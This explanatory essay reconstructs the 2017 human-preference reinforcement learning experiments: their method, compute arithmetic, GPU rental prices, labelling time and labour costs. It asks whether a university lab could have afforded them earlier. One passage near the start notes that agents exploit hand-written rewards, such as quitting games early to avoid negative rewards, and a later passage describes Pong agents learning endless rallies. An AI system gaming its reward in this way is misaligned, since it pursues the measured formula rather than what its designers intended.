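# What the 2017 experiments in deep reinforcement learning from human preferences cost, and whether a university lab could have run them earlier

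## The 2017 experiments and the costs to be counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer program on people's judgments of its behaviour. Most people have encountered it through chatbots, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release. But the experiments that researchers often cite as the start of the field, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), used old video games and simulated robots rather than language.

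In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents on fifteen tasks by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London. The team estimated that one Atari agent cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour.

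A graduate student could pay that out of pocket, yet the result came from two well-funded private labs in 2017 rather than from a university some years earlier. The explanation depends largely on which costs one counts, and knowing what the experiments consisted of helps to identify them.

### Agents, rewards and simulators

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. *Part 1* of an online course by OpenAI introduces the standard terms. The learning program is the agent, and the world it acts in is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (in a video game, the picture on the screen) and chooses an action. It also receives a reward, a number that rates how things are going. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, and training changes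 those numbers to increase the total reward.

This takes a great deal of practice, so researchers mostly work in simulators, programs that imitate an environment and run faster than real time. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the usual simulator for Atari games, which is built around an emulator of the Atari 2600 home console. The simulator produces 60 frames a second at normal speed and up to 6,000 at full speed, and it typically computes the reward from changes in the game's score. In the 2017 experiments one step covers four frames, so a second of play at normal speed contains 15 steps. The robot tasks use MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how jointed bodies move and collide.

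An Atari game comes with a score, but for most tasks somebody has to write the reward by hand. This can be hard. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where it is not obvious what formula, applied to the robot's sensor readings, would be high for a good scrambled egg and low for everything else. A formula that is nearly right can also go badly wrong, because the agent maximises the formula rather than what its writer intended. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

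Deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A person could in principle watch the agent and supply the reward directly, but scoring a thousand hours of play in real time would take 25 working weeks for one agent on one game. The 2017 method reduces this work by training a second neural network, the reward predictor, to imitate the person's judgments. In these experiments, the person then had to look at less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

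### Three processes running at once

The system consists of three processes:

1. The agent acts in the simulator. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase reward, except that the reward now comes from the reward predictor and not from the game.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person answers that one clip is better, that they are tied, or that it is impossible to tell. The system throws away the "can't tell" answers.
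3. The reward predictor learns from the stored answers, by adjusting its numbers until its rewards fit the choices people made.

All three work without waiting for one another. The agent keeps practising while the person thinks, and always uses the latest version of the reward predictor.

For the first process, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used existing algorithms nearly unchanged. The Atari experiments used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which gathers experience from 16 copies of the game in parallel. The robot experiments used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can shift in one update. Both belong to a family of algorithms chosen because it copes well with a reward that keeps changing.

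The researchers trained three reward predictors, each on a different random sample of the answers, and used the average of their outputs as the reward. To choose clips, they generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. This was meant to focus people's time on pairs where the predictions were uncertain, but in some tasks, picking pairs at random gave better results.

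The timing of the comparisons mattered more. When the experimenters collected them all at the beginning, the agent performed poorly. An untrained agent shows only a narrow range of behaviour, and as it improves it reaches situations that no one has judged, where the predictor's rewards are guesses. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. A lab therefore cannot buy all the comparisons in advance and run the computers later, because people have to be available while the agent trains.

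### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison is only a choice between two clips, yet the agent needs a number at every step. The link between them is a formula for the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2. Write $R_1$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip 1, and $R_2$ for the same sum over clip 2. Then

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

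This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use the same idea, so the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

Suppose two clips have three steps each. (The real clips have 25 steps in Atari and 15 to 60 in the robot tasks.) If the predictor assigns rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to the first clip and 0.1, 0 and −0.1 to the second, the sums are 1 and 0. The formula then gives a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73, that a person will choose the first clip.

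Once the person has answered, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to that answer. This loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the person chose clip 1 and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the person chose clip 2. The adjustment to each sum is proportional to the probability that the predictor gave to the clip the person did not choose, so it is also larger if the person chose clip 2 (0.73) than if they chose clip 1 (0.27). A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

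"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is glaring. In the example, this lowers the probability from 0.73 to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.71$. It also caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95%, which limits the damage a single careless click can do.

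A comparison doesn't identify which steps in a clip affected the person's choice. The predictor has to learn this from many clips, in which the same events recur alongside different ones. It can then assign a reward to any step, including the vast majority that no person ever sees, which is why the method saves human time.

### Fifteen tasks, and how well the method did

The eight robot tasks are Hopper (a one-legged robot), Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant, Reacher, Pendulum and Double-pendulum. In the first five, better behaviour broadly means moving to the right, though for Ant staying upright comes first. In Reacher, an arm must bring its tip close to a target, and in the pendulum tasks the agent must keep one or two poles pointing up. The table gives the seven Atari games. It distinguishes human comparisons from synthetic labels, which are comparisons a program answers instantly from the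 task's true reward. Synthetic labels are free and always correct, which makes them useful for testing the method.

| Game | What a better clip shows | Result, against ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shooting enemy ships, not getting shot | Synthetic labels match it or come close |
| Pong | Knocking the ball past the opponent | Synthetic labels match it or come close |
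| Seaquest | Shooting fish and submarines, picking up divers | Synthetic labels get near it, more slowly |
| Qbert | Changing the colour of blocks without falling off | Synthetic labels get near it, more slowly; with human labels the agent never beats the first level |
| SpaceInvaders | Shooting enemy ships, not getting shot | Synthetic labels fall short, though the agent often passes the first level |
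| Breakout | Breaking blocks without losing the ball | Synthetic labels fall short, with a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Passing other cars | Human labels do better than the true reward |

Christiano and colleagues tried to ensure that the agents learned about the task only from the comparisons. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and removed the signal that an episode had ended, since a robot that learns its episodes end when it falls has learned something about the task without the comparisons.

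On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent that trained on the true reward. Atari was harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents mostly did about as well as with the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Enduro was an exception, where agents did better with human comparisons. An agent that drives at random hardly ever passes a car, so it gets little reward to learn from, but the human judges gave credit for any progress towards passing one. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement by Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), describes the Enduro result as superhuman and lists Breakout and Qbert as games where the method did not work at all. That sounds harsher than the table, but the table's Breakout scores come from synthetic labels, so the two accounts may not conflict.

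The researchers also taught three behaviours for which no reward existed. The best known is a backflip by the Hopper robot, learned from 900 comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took under an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience for the agent. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and found the resulting flip less elegant. The other two behaviours were a Cheetah running on one leg (800 comparisons) and an Enduro car keeping level with the traffic (about 1,300). All three can be checked only on video because they have no score, and the researchers made the comparisons themselves. Later work supports the general scale of effort, however. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a double backflip learned from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes,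 using a newer interface.

There is less evidence for human comparisons than for synthetic ones. Each result with synthetic labels averages five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, whereas each result with human labels comes from a single run. For Reacher and Cheetah, one of the paper's authors made the comparisons instead of a contractor. I would be wary of concluding much from the human result on any one game, but the pattern across fifteen tasks is hard to attribute to chance.

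### The cost of a run and the cost of finding out

Five kinds of cost went into these results:

- simulation and computation, meaning the simulator steps and the processors and graphics cards (GPUs) that ran the simulator and trained the networks
- the hours people spent comparing clips
- the labelling website, and the software that connected it to a training run in progress
- repeated runs
- the time of the researchers.

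The list of costs includes repeated runs because the same deep reinforcement learning code can succeed on a task from one random start and fail from another. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that this variance makes published results hard to interpret. A researcher therefore can't tell from a single run whether a method works.

The $25 and the $36 cover only the first two items, and only for one successful Atari run. This is the run cost, which is what someone pays for one more agent when they already have working code and know the right settings. Nobody was in that position in 2016. The researchers had to find out whether the method worked at all, which meant paying for failed runs, comparisons with ordinary reinforcement learning, and ablations, in which they removed one part of the method at a time to see what it contributed. The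 discovery cost is the total of all these expenses and the pay of the people who wrote and debugged the code.

A whole project can cost far more than a single run, even for someone who has the paper in hand. *Lessons learned reproducing a deep reinforcement learning paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes rebuilding the system as a side project. A single Pong run cost about $5. The whole project took eight months and cost about $850 in computing, about 170 times as much as that run. Rahtz also knew from the start that the method could be made to work, which the original researchers did not.

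For a university lab in, say, 2014, the run cost was therefore at most part of the obstacle, and may not have been one at all. The basic idea was already available. Kaufmann and colleagues recount that two research groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. But no one had shown that it would work with neural networks and on tasks as complex as Atari games. The question is whether a well-resourced university lab, at some point between 2012 and 2016, could have met the discovery cost with the simulators, algorithms, hardware and staff it had at the time.

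## Simulator steps, processors and GPU time for one run

Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent for 50 million steps. Each step covers four frames, so a run contains 200 million frames. At the console's normal speed, that is about 930 hours of play, or 39 days without a break.

The team reports that training took about a day. Completing 50 million steps in 24 hours requires about 580 steps a second. A2C runs 16 copies of the game, so each copy has to run at about 36 steps a second, or 145 frames a second at four frames a step. That is only 2.4 times as fast as the game runs for a human player, and the emulator can reach 6,000 frames a second. Running the games was therefore undemanding, and most of the computation went into the neural networks.

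### The A2C cycle

Each cycle of A2C advances all 16 games by five steps. At each step, the policy network takes in the current picture from each game and outputs a probability for every possible action, along with an estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect. This estimate is the "critic" in "actor-critic". The program then uses the probabilities to draw an action for each game and advances all the games by one step.

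The program then learns from these 80 steps. For each step, it compares the rewards that followed with the critic's estimate, and the difference is the "advantage" in the algorithm's name. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, and it corrects the critic. The program then discards the 80 steps and starts again. A run of 50 million steps contains 625,000 of these cycles, so each can take about 0.14 seconds if the run is to finish in a day.

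The other settings were standard:

- The discount rate is 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away (about seven seconds of play) counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.
- An entropy bonus of 0.01 pays the agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, so that it goes on exploring.
- The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, starts at 0.0007 and falls in a straight line towards zero at 80 million steps. The researchers stopped at 50 million; the full 80 million would have taken about 1.6 days at the same speed.

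Christiano and colleagues took these values from ordinary reinforcement learning. They rescaled the reward predictor's output to a standard deviation of 0.05 so that the values would still work without retuning. Searching for new A2C settings would have taken many extra day-long runs.

### The machine and its price

In a footnote, the team says the computer was a virtual machine on Google's cloud with 16 CPUs and one Nvidia K80 GPU, which cost about $700 a month. That is $23 a day, and they say a run cost about $25.

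Renting the GPU for a day cost about $17, nearly three quarters of the total. Google opened K80 rental to the public only in February 2017, and *GPUs are now available for Google Compute Engine and Cloud Machine Learning* (Barrus, 2017) gives the US price as $0.70 an hour.

The price also indicates that "one K80" almost certainly meant a single GPU chip. The K80 is a circuit board with two GPU chips, which Google rented out individually. Two chips would have cost about $1,000 a month, more than the team paid for the whole machine. NVIDIA lists the full board at 5.6 trillion operations a second in single precision, the usual number format for neural networks at the time, and at up to 8.74 trillion with GPU Boost, which raises the clock speed when conditions allow. A single chip therefore peaks at 2.8 trillion operations a second, or about 4.4 trillion with the boost.

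### Counting the arithmetic

The published layer sizes are enough to estimate how much computation the GPU had to do. The count below treats each multiplication and each addition as one operation, as GPU makers do when they quote peak speeds.

The policy network uses the design that DeepMind published for DQN in 2015. Its input is a stack of four successive pictures, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The first layer applies 32 small filters at each of 20 × 20 = 400 positions on this stack. Each filter consists of 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 numbers, which the program multiplies by the pixels underneath before adding up the results. This takes 32 × 256 × 400, or about 3.3 million, multiplications and nearly as many additions. The next two layers have 64 filters of size 4 × 4 and 64 of size 3 × 3. They are followed by a layer of 512 units, each connected to every output of the third layer. One pass through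 the network takes about 9.3 million multiplications, or 19 million operations including additions.

Choosing an action takes one forward pass through the network. Learning from a step takes about three times as much work. The program runs the network forward once, then works backward through it to find how each of its numbers should change, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much work as the forward pass.

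The reward predictor takes the same stack of four pictures as input. It has four layers of 16 filters each, of sizes 7 × 7, 5 × 5, 3 × 3 and 3 × 3, then a layer of 64 units, then a single output, the reward. One pass takes about 6.5 million operations, a third as many as the policy network. But there are three predictors and each runs on every step, so predicting rewards takes about as much computation as choosing the actions.

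Training the predictors takes the most computation. Christiano and colleagues report that on their hardware the predictor typically processed one label for every 10 steps the agent took. Each label contains two clips of 25 steps, so processing it means running the predictor forward and backward on 50 inputs, or five for every step the agent took.

| Work | Network passes per step | Operations per step (millions) | Operations in 50 million steps |
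|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, choosing actions | 1 | 19 | $0.9 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Policy, learning | 3 | 56 | $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Reward prediction, three predictors | 3 | 19 | $1.0 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Reward-predictor training | 15 | 97 | $4.9 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Total | | about 190 | $9.6 \times 10^{15}$ |

So a network a third of the size of the policy needs more arithmetic for its training than the policy needs for acting and learning combined. This is because the program reuses the labels. People supply only 5,500 in a run, but the program keeps the latest 3,000 in memory and loops over them continuously. At one label per 10 steps, it processes 5 million labels over a run, which means it uses each human judgment about 900 times on average.

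Of the assumptions behind the total, the label rate matters most. Christiano and colleagues don't specify whether one label per 10 steps is the rate for each of the three predictors or for all three combined. The table assumes the combined rate. If the rate applies to each predictor, predictor training rises to $14.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations and the total doubles to $1.9 \times 10^{16}$.

Rahtz's independent reproduction is weak evidence about which reading is right. One label per 10 steps, at 580 steps a second, is 58 labels a second. Rahtz says that pretraining a single predictor on 500 labels takes half an hour on a machine with a GPU. With his program's default of 200 passes over the data, that is at most 56 labels a second. Processing 58 a second for each of three predictors, on a chip that was also training the policy, would have been a good deal faster. But the two programs may well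 have organised the work differently, so both readings remain possible.

The other assumptions matter less. The count is based on the predictor's filters staying within the edges of the picture. If the program padded the edges with zeros, the predictor's share would grow by about half, and the total would be between $1.2$ and $2.7 \times 10^{16}$. The program also makes 200 passes over the first 500 labels before the agent starts to learn, which adds only about 2% to the predictor's training.

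A run therefore takes roughly $1$ to $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations. One K80 chip would need one to two hours for this at its basic peak speed, or 40 to 75 minutes with the boost. The actual run took a day, so the chip averaged about 4% to 8% of its basic peak.

### Why one or two hours of arithmetic took a day

The chip reaches its peak speed only when all 2,496 of its processing units are busy, and A2C gives them little work at a time. To choose actions, the program sends the GPU 16 stacks of pictures. At peak speed, the arithmetic for these would take about a tenth of a millisecond, and a learning update on 80 steps would take less than two milliseconds. Fixed delays, such as those from moving data to the GPU and starting each calculation, easily exceed these times.

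Babaeizadeh, Frosio and colleagues (2016) measured these delays in *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU*. They ran A3C, the asynchronous counterpart of A2C, on several machines. On one with a faster GPU, a game waited an average of 108 milliseconds for the network to choose its next action. The GPU's calculation took only 10% of that time. The rest was spent collecting requests from many games into a batch and calling the prediction function in Python, a slow programming language. Overhead took up 59% of the time for a learning update. Adding another layer to the network reduced the number of updates per second by only 7%, which suggests that arithmetic wasn't what limited the speed.

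One of their test machines, with 16 processor cores and a K80, closely resembles the one in the 2017 experiments. It reached 1,248 steps a second, and the GPU was in use for 60% of the time. That percentage overstates how much of the GPU's capacity was used, because it counts any moment at which the GPU is running something, however small. Their network needed only about 6 million operations per pass, so acting and learning at that speed took roughly 30 billion operations a second, or about 1% of one chip's peak.

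The processors also had spare capacity. A single processor running the emulator at its full 6,000 frames a second would produce 200 million frames in about nine hours. The rented machine provided 16 processors for 24 hours, or 384 processor-hours, which is about forty times as much. Shrinking the pictures and passing them between programs takes additional time, but hardly enough to use up the difference.

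Part of the explanation is that the games and the network take turns. The network can't choose actions until all 16 games have produced their next picture, and the games can't advance until they have their actions. Stooke and Abbeel (2018), in *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the two take equally long, each is idle half the time. Every round also lasts as long as its slowest game. They divided the games into two groups, so that the GPU serves one group while the other advances, and ran several games on each processor to even out the delays. With 16 games, five processor cores and one GPU (a P100, newer and faster than the K80), their version of A2C, which had no reward predictor to train, completed 50 million steps in 3.8 hours.

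A more modest set-up was also fast. *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clemente, Castejón and Chandra, 2017) came out in May 2017, a month before the preference paper. It used a synchronous actor-critic method much like A2C, with a version of the same DQN network. Clemente was at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and the other two worked at the research arm of Telenor, a telephone company. They trained an agent for 115 million steps in 15 hours on a computer with a four-core desktop processor and a GTX 980 Ti, a graphics card sold for gaming. At that rate, 50 million steps would take six and a half hours.

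| Program | Hardware | Steps per second | Hours for 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, three reward predictors | 16 CPUs, one K80 chip | about 580 | about 24 |
| Rahtz, one reward predictor | 16 cores, no GPU | 430 | 33 |
| Babaeizadeh and colleagues, smaller network | 16 cores, K80 | 1,248 | 11 |
| Babaeizadeh and colleagues, smaller network | 16 cores, no GPU | 300 | 46 |
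| Clemente and colleagues | 4 cores, GTX 980 Ti | 2,100 | 6.5 |
| Stooke and Abbeel | 5 cores, one P100 | 3,700 | 3.8 |

Most of the speeds and times in this table are converted from published run lengths. Only Christiano and his colleagues, and Rahtz, trained a reward predictor, so the other rows show what training the policy alone would take.

The reward predictors could account for the difference between 11 hours and a day. In one of the configurations that Clemente and colleagues timed, the games took about half of the time and the network 37%. By the count above, the predictors add between 1.6 and 4.2 times the policy's own arithmetic. Adding 1.6 to 4.2 times that 37% would make a run 60% to 150% longer, which turns 11 hours into 18 to 28, a range that includes a day. This is only a plausibility check, because it combines measurements from two different programs and assumes that time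 grows in proportion to arithmetic.

The comparison with Rahtz matters more for a university lab. His program trained a Pong agent for 20 million steps, with synthetic labels, in about 13 hours on a 16-core machine with no GPU. At that pace, a full run of 50 million steps would take about a day and a third. His program had less to compute because he used one predictor instead of three and left out some of the paper's refinements. Still, a group willing to wait could evidently do without the GPU, the most expensive component of the 2017 machine. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced the A3C algorithm, reports Atari results after one day and after four days of training on 16 CPU cores.

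The 2017 team also had little reason to make its program faster. Doubling the speed would have saved about $12 per run, while the labels for a run cost about $36. And one person needs about five hours to label the comparisons, so a run much shorter than that would have ended before the person finished labeling.

A run on the standard games took 50 million steps, but teaching the Enduro agent to keep level with other cars took only 4 million frames of play. Even if "frames" here means steps, that is less than two hours at 580 steps a second.

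### The robot tasks

In the simulated robot tasks, the agent receives a short list of numbers for the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, rather than pictures. The networks can therefore be tiny, and the processors that simulate the physics matter more than the GPU.

Each TRPO update takes more computation than an A2C update. The algorithm searches for the largest policy change that keeps the new action probabilities within a set distance of the old ones, and this search requires additional passes through the network. The limit on policy changes makes training less likely to collapse after one bad update.

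Christiano and colleagues used a discount rate of 0.995, which makes the agent look about twice as many steps ahead as in the Atari games. They set λ, which controls how much the algorithm relies on observed rewards rather than its own estimate of later rewards, to 0.97. The entropy bonus was the only setting they adjusted in either set of experiments. TRPO normally relies on its limit on policy changes to keep the agent exploring, but they found that this can be too little when the reward keeps changing. They set the bonus to 0.01, or 0.001 for Swimmer.

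The reward predictor for these tasks has two layers of 64 units. For Hopper, the input is 11 readings from the joints and body plus 3 motor commands. One pass takes about 10,000 operations, some 600 times fewer than a pass through the Atari predictor.

Christiano and colleagues don't give the number of steps or the hardware for any of the robot tasks. The best evidence is OpenAI's report that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. The number of steps depends on how long each one lasts, and the sources imply different lengths. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the successor to the collection of tasks that the team used, gives a default of 0.008 seconds of simulated time for Hopper, the robot that did the backflip. Seventy hours would then be 31.5 million steps. But the 2017 paper describes 1.5-second robot clips as containing 15 to 60 steps, which implies steps of 0.025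 to 0.1 seconds and a total of 2.5 to 10 million. The team may have changed the timing, or played the clips at a different speed from the simulation.

The labelling schedule suggests a similar scale. The rate of new labels halves after 2 million frames in the robot tasks and after 5 million in Atari. If the researchers scaled the schedule to the length of a run, and used "frames" and "steps" to mean the same thing, a robot run would have lasted two-fifths as long as an Atari run, or around 20 million steps.

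Runs of any of these lengths need very little computation. If the policy network is about as large as the predictor, and we allow the equivalent of 100 passes per step for acting, TRPO's updates and training the predictors, then 31.5 million steps take about $3 \times 10^{13}$ operations. That is 1/300 of the low estimate for an Atari run, and a K80 chip at peak speed would finish in about 11 seconds.

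Simulation takes most of the time. Christiano and colleagues write that they trained the backflip "in less than an hour", while OpenAI says the person's share of the work took under an hour. The whole run probably lasted an hour, because the person has to make the comparisons while the agent trains, though neither source states this explicitly. If so, the simulator ran about 70 times faster than real time, or between 700 and 8,750 steps a second, depending on how long a step was.

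A single processor might struggle with the upper end of that range, but the work is easy to split up because each processor can run its own copy of the simulated robot. *rl-teacher*, an open-source implementation that Christiano and Amodei helped design, does this with a parallel version of TRPO. Its instructions recommend a server with many CPUs for faster training and don't mention a GPU. The published experiments may have used a different setup.

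Run times for other algorithms on similar problems suggest an upper limit for the other robot tasks. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that A3C found good solutions to a range of MuJoCo tasks in less than 24 hours each, and usually within a few hours. A robot run in 2017 therefore probably took between one hour and one day on a machine with many processors. Even a full day on the same rented computer as the Atari runs would have cost no more than $25, and nearly three quarters of that would have paid for a GPU that these tasks barely needed.

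## Human comparisons: how many, how long, at what price

Computing for one Atari run cost about $25, and paying people to judge the clips cost about $36. Christiano and colleagues calculated the second figure by multiplying an hourly wage by the hours worked, which depended on how many comparisons the task needed and how quickly people answered.

People needed 3 to 5 seconds for the average answer. The table works out the time for each kind of task and for the whole paper, with its eight robot tasks, seven Atari games and three behaviours with no score:

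| Task | Comparisons | Hours at 3 seconds each | Hours at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot task | 700 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| One Atari game | 5,500 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Backflip | 900 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Running on one leg | 800 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Keeping level in Enduro | about 1,300 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Everything in the paper | about 47,100 | 39 | 65 |

Christiano and colleagues put the human time at 30 minutes to 5 hours per experiment. The lower end fits a robot task at about 3 seconds per answer. The upper end looks slightly low, because 5,500 answers for an Atari game in 5 hours means 3.3 seconds each, close to the fastest pace they report. Their cost estimate assumes about 5,000 answers in 5 hours, or 3.6 seconds each. At that pace, an Atari game takes 5.5 hours of human time and all the paper's experiments take about 47 hours, a little more than one person's working week.

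The introduction to "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives a minimum of fifteen minutes instead of thirty. At 3 seconds each, 700 comparisons would take 35 minutes, so the lower figure may refer to an easy task that an agent learned long before the last label came in.

Contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm made about 42,700 of the comparisons. The researchers made the other 4,400, or 9% of the total, for Reacher, Cheetah and the three behaviours with no score. Using outsiders was a fairly demanding test by the field's standards. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 which found that researchers had tried fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves.

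### What the answers cost

The $36 is the price of 5 hours at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. That wage did not change between 2009 and 2017, so the estimate would have been the same in any year from 2012 to 2016. A lab that wanted careful work might have paid more:

| Hourly pay | One Atari run, 5 hours | One Atari run, 7.6 hours | Everything in the paper, 39–65 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.25 | $36 | $55 | $280–$470 |
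| $15 | $75 | $115 | $590–$980 |
| $30 | $150 | $229 | $1,180–$1,960 |

Even at $30 an hour, all the human labels in the paper would have cost less than $2,000 in total. But higher pay weakens one of the paper's arguments. Christiano and colleagues suggest that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already costs about as much as non-expert feedback. At $30 an hour, the labels for an Atari run cost six times as much as the computing, so a method that needed half as many labels would be well worth having.

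These totals cover only the seconds people spent on answers that the team reports. They leave out several other things:

- **Waiting.** An Atari run lasts about a day, but the person works for only about 5 hours of it. Keeping someone on duty for all 24 hours would cost $174 at the minimum wage. The real figure was probably much lower, because one person can switch between runs. The instructions also warn contractors that the server sometimes runs out of clips, and tell them to wait a minute and refresh the page.
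- **Discarded answers.** Christiano and colleagues don't specify whether their counts include the "can't tell" answers. If they don't, and one answer in ten was a "can't tell", people gave about 11% more answers than the table shows. The share probably varied by task. The instructions for Pendulum predict "a lot" of such answers, because the pole is often off the screen.
- **Practice.** Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. The team thanks four contractors by name, among others. Four people playing all seven games would need 2.3 hours.
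- **Pilot runs.** The team mentions early experiments with clips of different lengths, which needed human judges. The contractors' instructions also cover keeping level with traffic in Enduro, although the researchers provided the labels for the published version of that behaviour. Contractors may therefore have labelled trial runs that never appeared in the paper.

Pilot runs are the hardest of these to estimate, and a group still looking for a working method could have needed many. But even at double the paper's total, to allow for all four, the labour would have cost less than $1,000 at the minimum wage.

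A lab could also have hired people online to do this work well before 2017. In 2005, Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay strangers to do small tasks.

Having labellers available at the right moment was harder. Christiano and colleagues had contractors book slots in a shared spreadsheet and message one of the researchers if no clips arrived for several minutes. A few student assistants would suit this arrangement better than a site where anyone can pick up tasks at any time. In either case, the lab would also have needed a labelling website connected to the training run.

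### Short clips and quick answers

Five hours is little human time for a game that takes an agent 930 hours of play to learn. One reason so little time was enough is that people compared clips instead of scoring them. The team chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than they gave scores. To test whether the choice also affected learning, the researchers trained predictors on the true total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that exact totals are hard to predict. On Atari, where the program keeps only the sign of each reward, neither approach was consistently better.

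Clip length also affected how many comparisons were needed. In tests on the robot tasks, the predictor learned much less from comparisons of single frames than from comparisons of clips, and the team concluded that matching the results with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. A longer clip is more informative than a short one, but each frame in it adds less.

The researchers had to weigh the information in a clip against the time people took to judge it. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, so cutting a clip below one or two seconds saved hardly any time. With longer clips, the time to answer rose roughly in line with the length. The best length is the point where answering time begins to rise, because extra footage up to that point adds almost no time. The team chose 1.5 seconds for the robots and 25 steps,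 or 1.7 seconds, for Atari. Earlier academic systems had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as those systems, with less than ten times as much human time.

The judgments were also kept simple. Contractors were instructed to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so they could still choose a clip in which the agent had only one life left. They answered with the arrow keys.

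Such fast answers also depend on a simple scene. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which five people compared 500 pairs of simulated traffic scenes for realism. The average time per comparison rose from 0.7 seconds to 42.1 seconds as the number of vehicles increased. A single robot on a plain background is near the easy end of that range. If the 2017 comparisons had taken 42 seconds each, one Atari game would have needed 64 hours of labour.

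### When people gave their answers

The team asked for many labels early and fewer later. For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons (175 of 700) came from an untrained agent that acted at random. After $T$ frames of training, the rate of new labels was proportional to

$$\frac{2 \times 10^6}{T + 2 \times 10^6}.$$

For Atari, 500 of the 5,500 comparisons came from the untrained agent. The program then lowered the rate every 5 million frames, so that it stayed roughly proportional to

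$$\frac{5 \times 10^6}{T + 5 \times 10^6}.$$

Without early labels, the agent might learn a bad policy from an untrained predictor and never recover. Later labels cover the new situations the agent reaches as it improves.

The Atari schedule gives an estimate of how busy a labeller was. If "frames" here means steps, and the run of 50 million steps is divided into ten equal parts of about 2.4 hours, the labelling rates in those parts are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. The 5,000 labels collected after the initial 500 then split into about 1,700 in the first part, 850 in the second and 170 in the last. In the first part, one labeller would have to answer every 5 seconds and would be busy for most of the 2.4 hours. In the last part, the labeller would answer every 50 seconds and work for 9 to 14 minutes in total. Including the initial 500, people supply 80% of the labels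 by the halfway point.

If "frames" instead means frames of the game, with four to a step, the schedule starts at one answer every 1.8 seconds. That is too fast for one person, so the first reading is more likely, although several contractors could have shared the work. The human runs followed the schedule only approximately because contractors worked at uneven rates.

The falling rate also limits how long the early labels matter. The predictor keeps only the latest 3,000 labels in memory, so by the end of a run it has dropped 2,500, nearly half of what the lab paid for. On the schedule above, these come from the untrained agent and roughly the first 7 million steps. By then they had served their purpose, which was to get the agent to the stage where the later comparisons were useful.

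### Choosing which clips to show

The program picked the pairs of clips on which the three predictors disagreed most, to avoid questions that would improve the predictors little. It measured disagreement by the variance in their estimates of the probability that a person would prefer the first clip.

Suppose the predictors' estimates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. Both average 0.5, but the variance is about 0.11 for the first pair and zero for the second, so the program shows the first. Any answer will contradict at least one predictor's estimate. The predictors all give even odds on the second pair already, and one more answer would barely change them.

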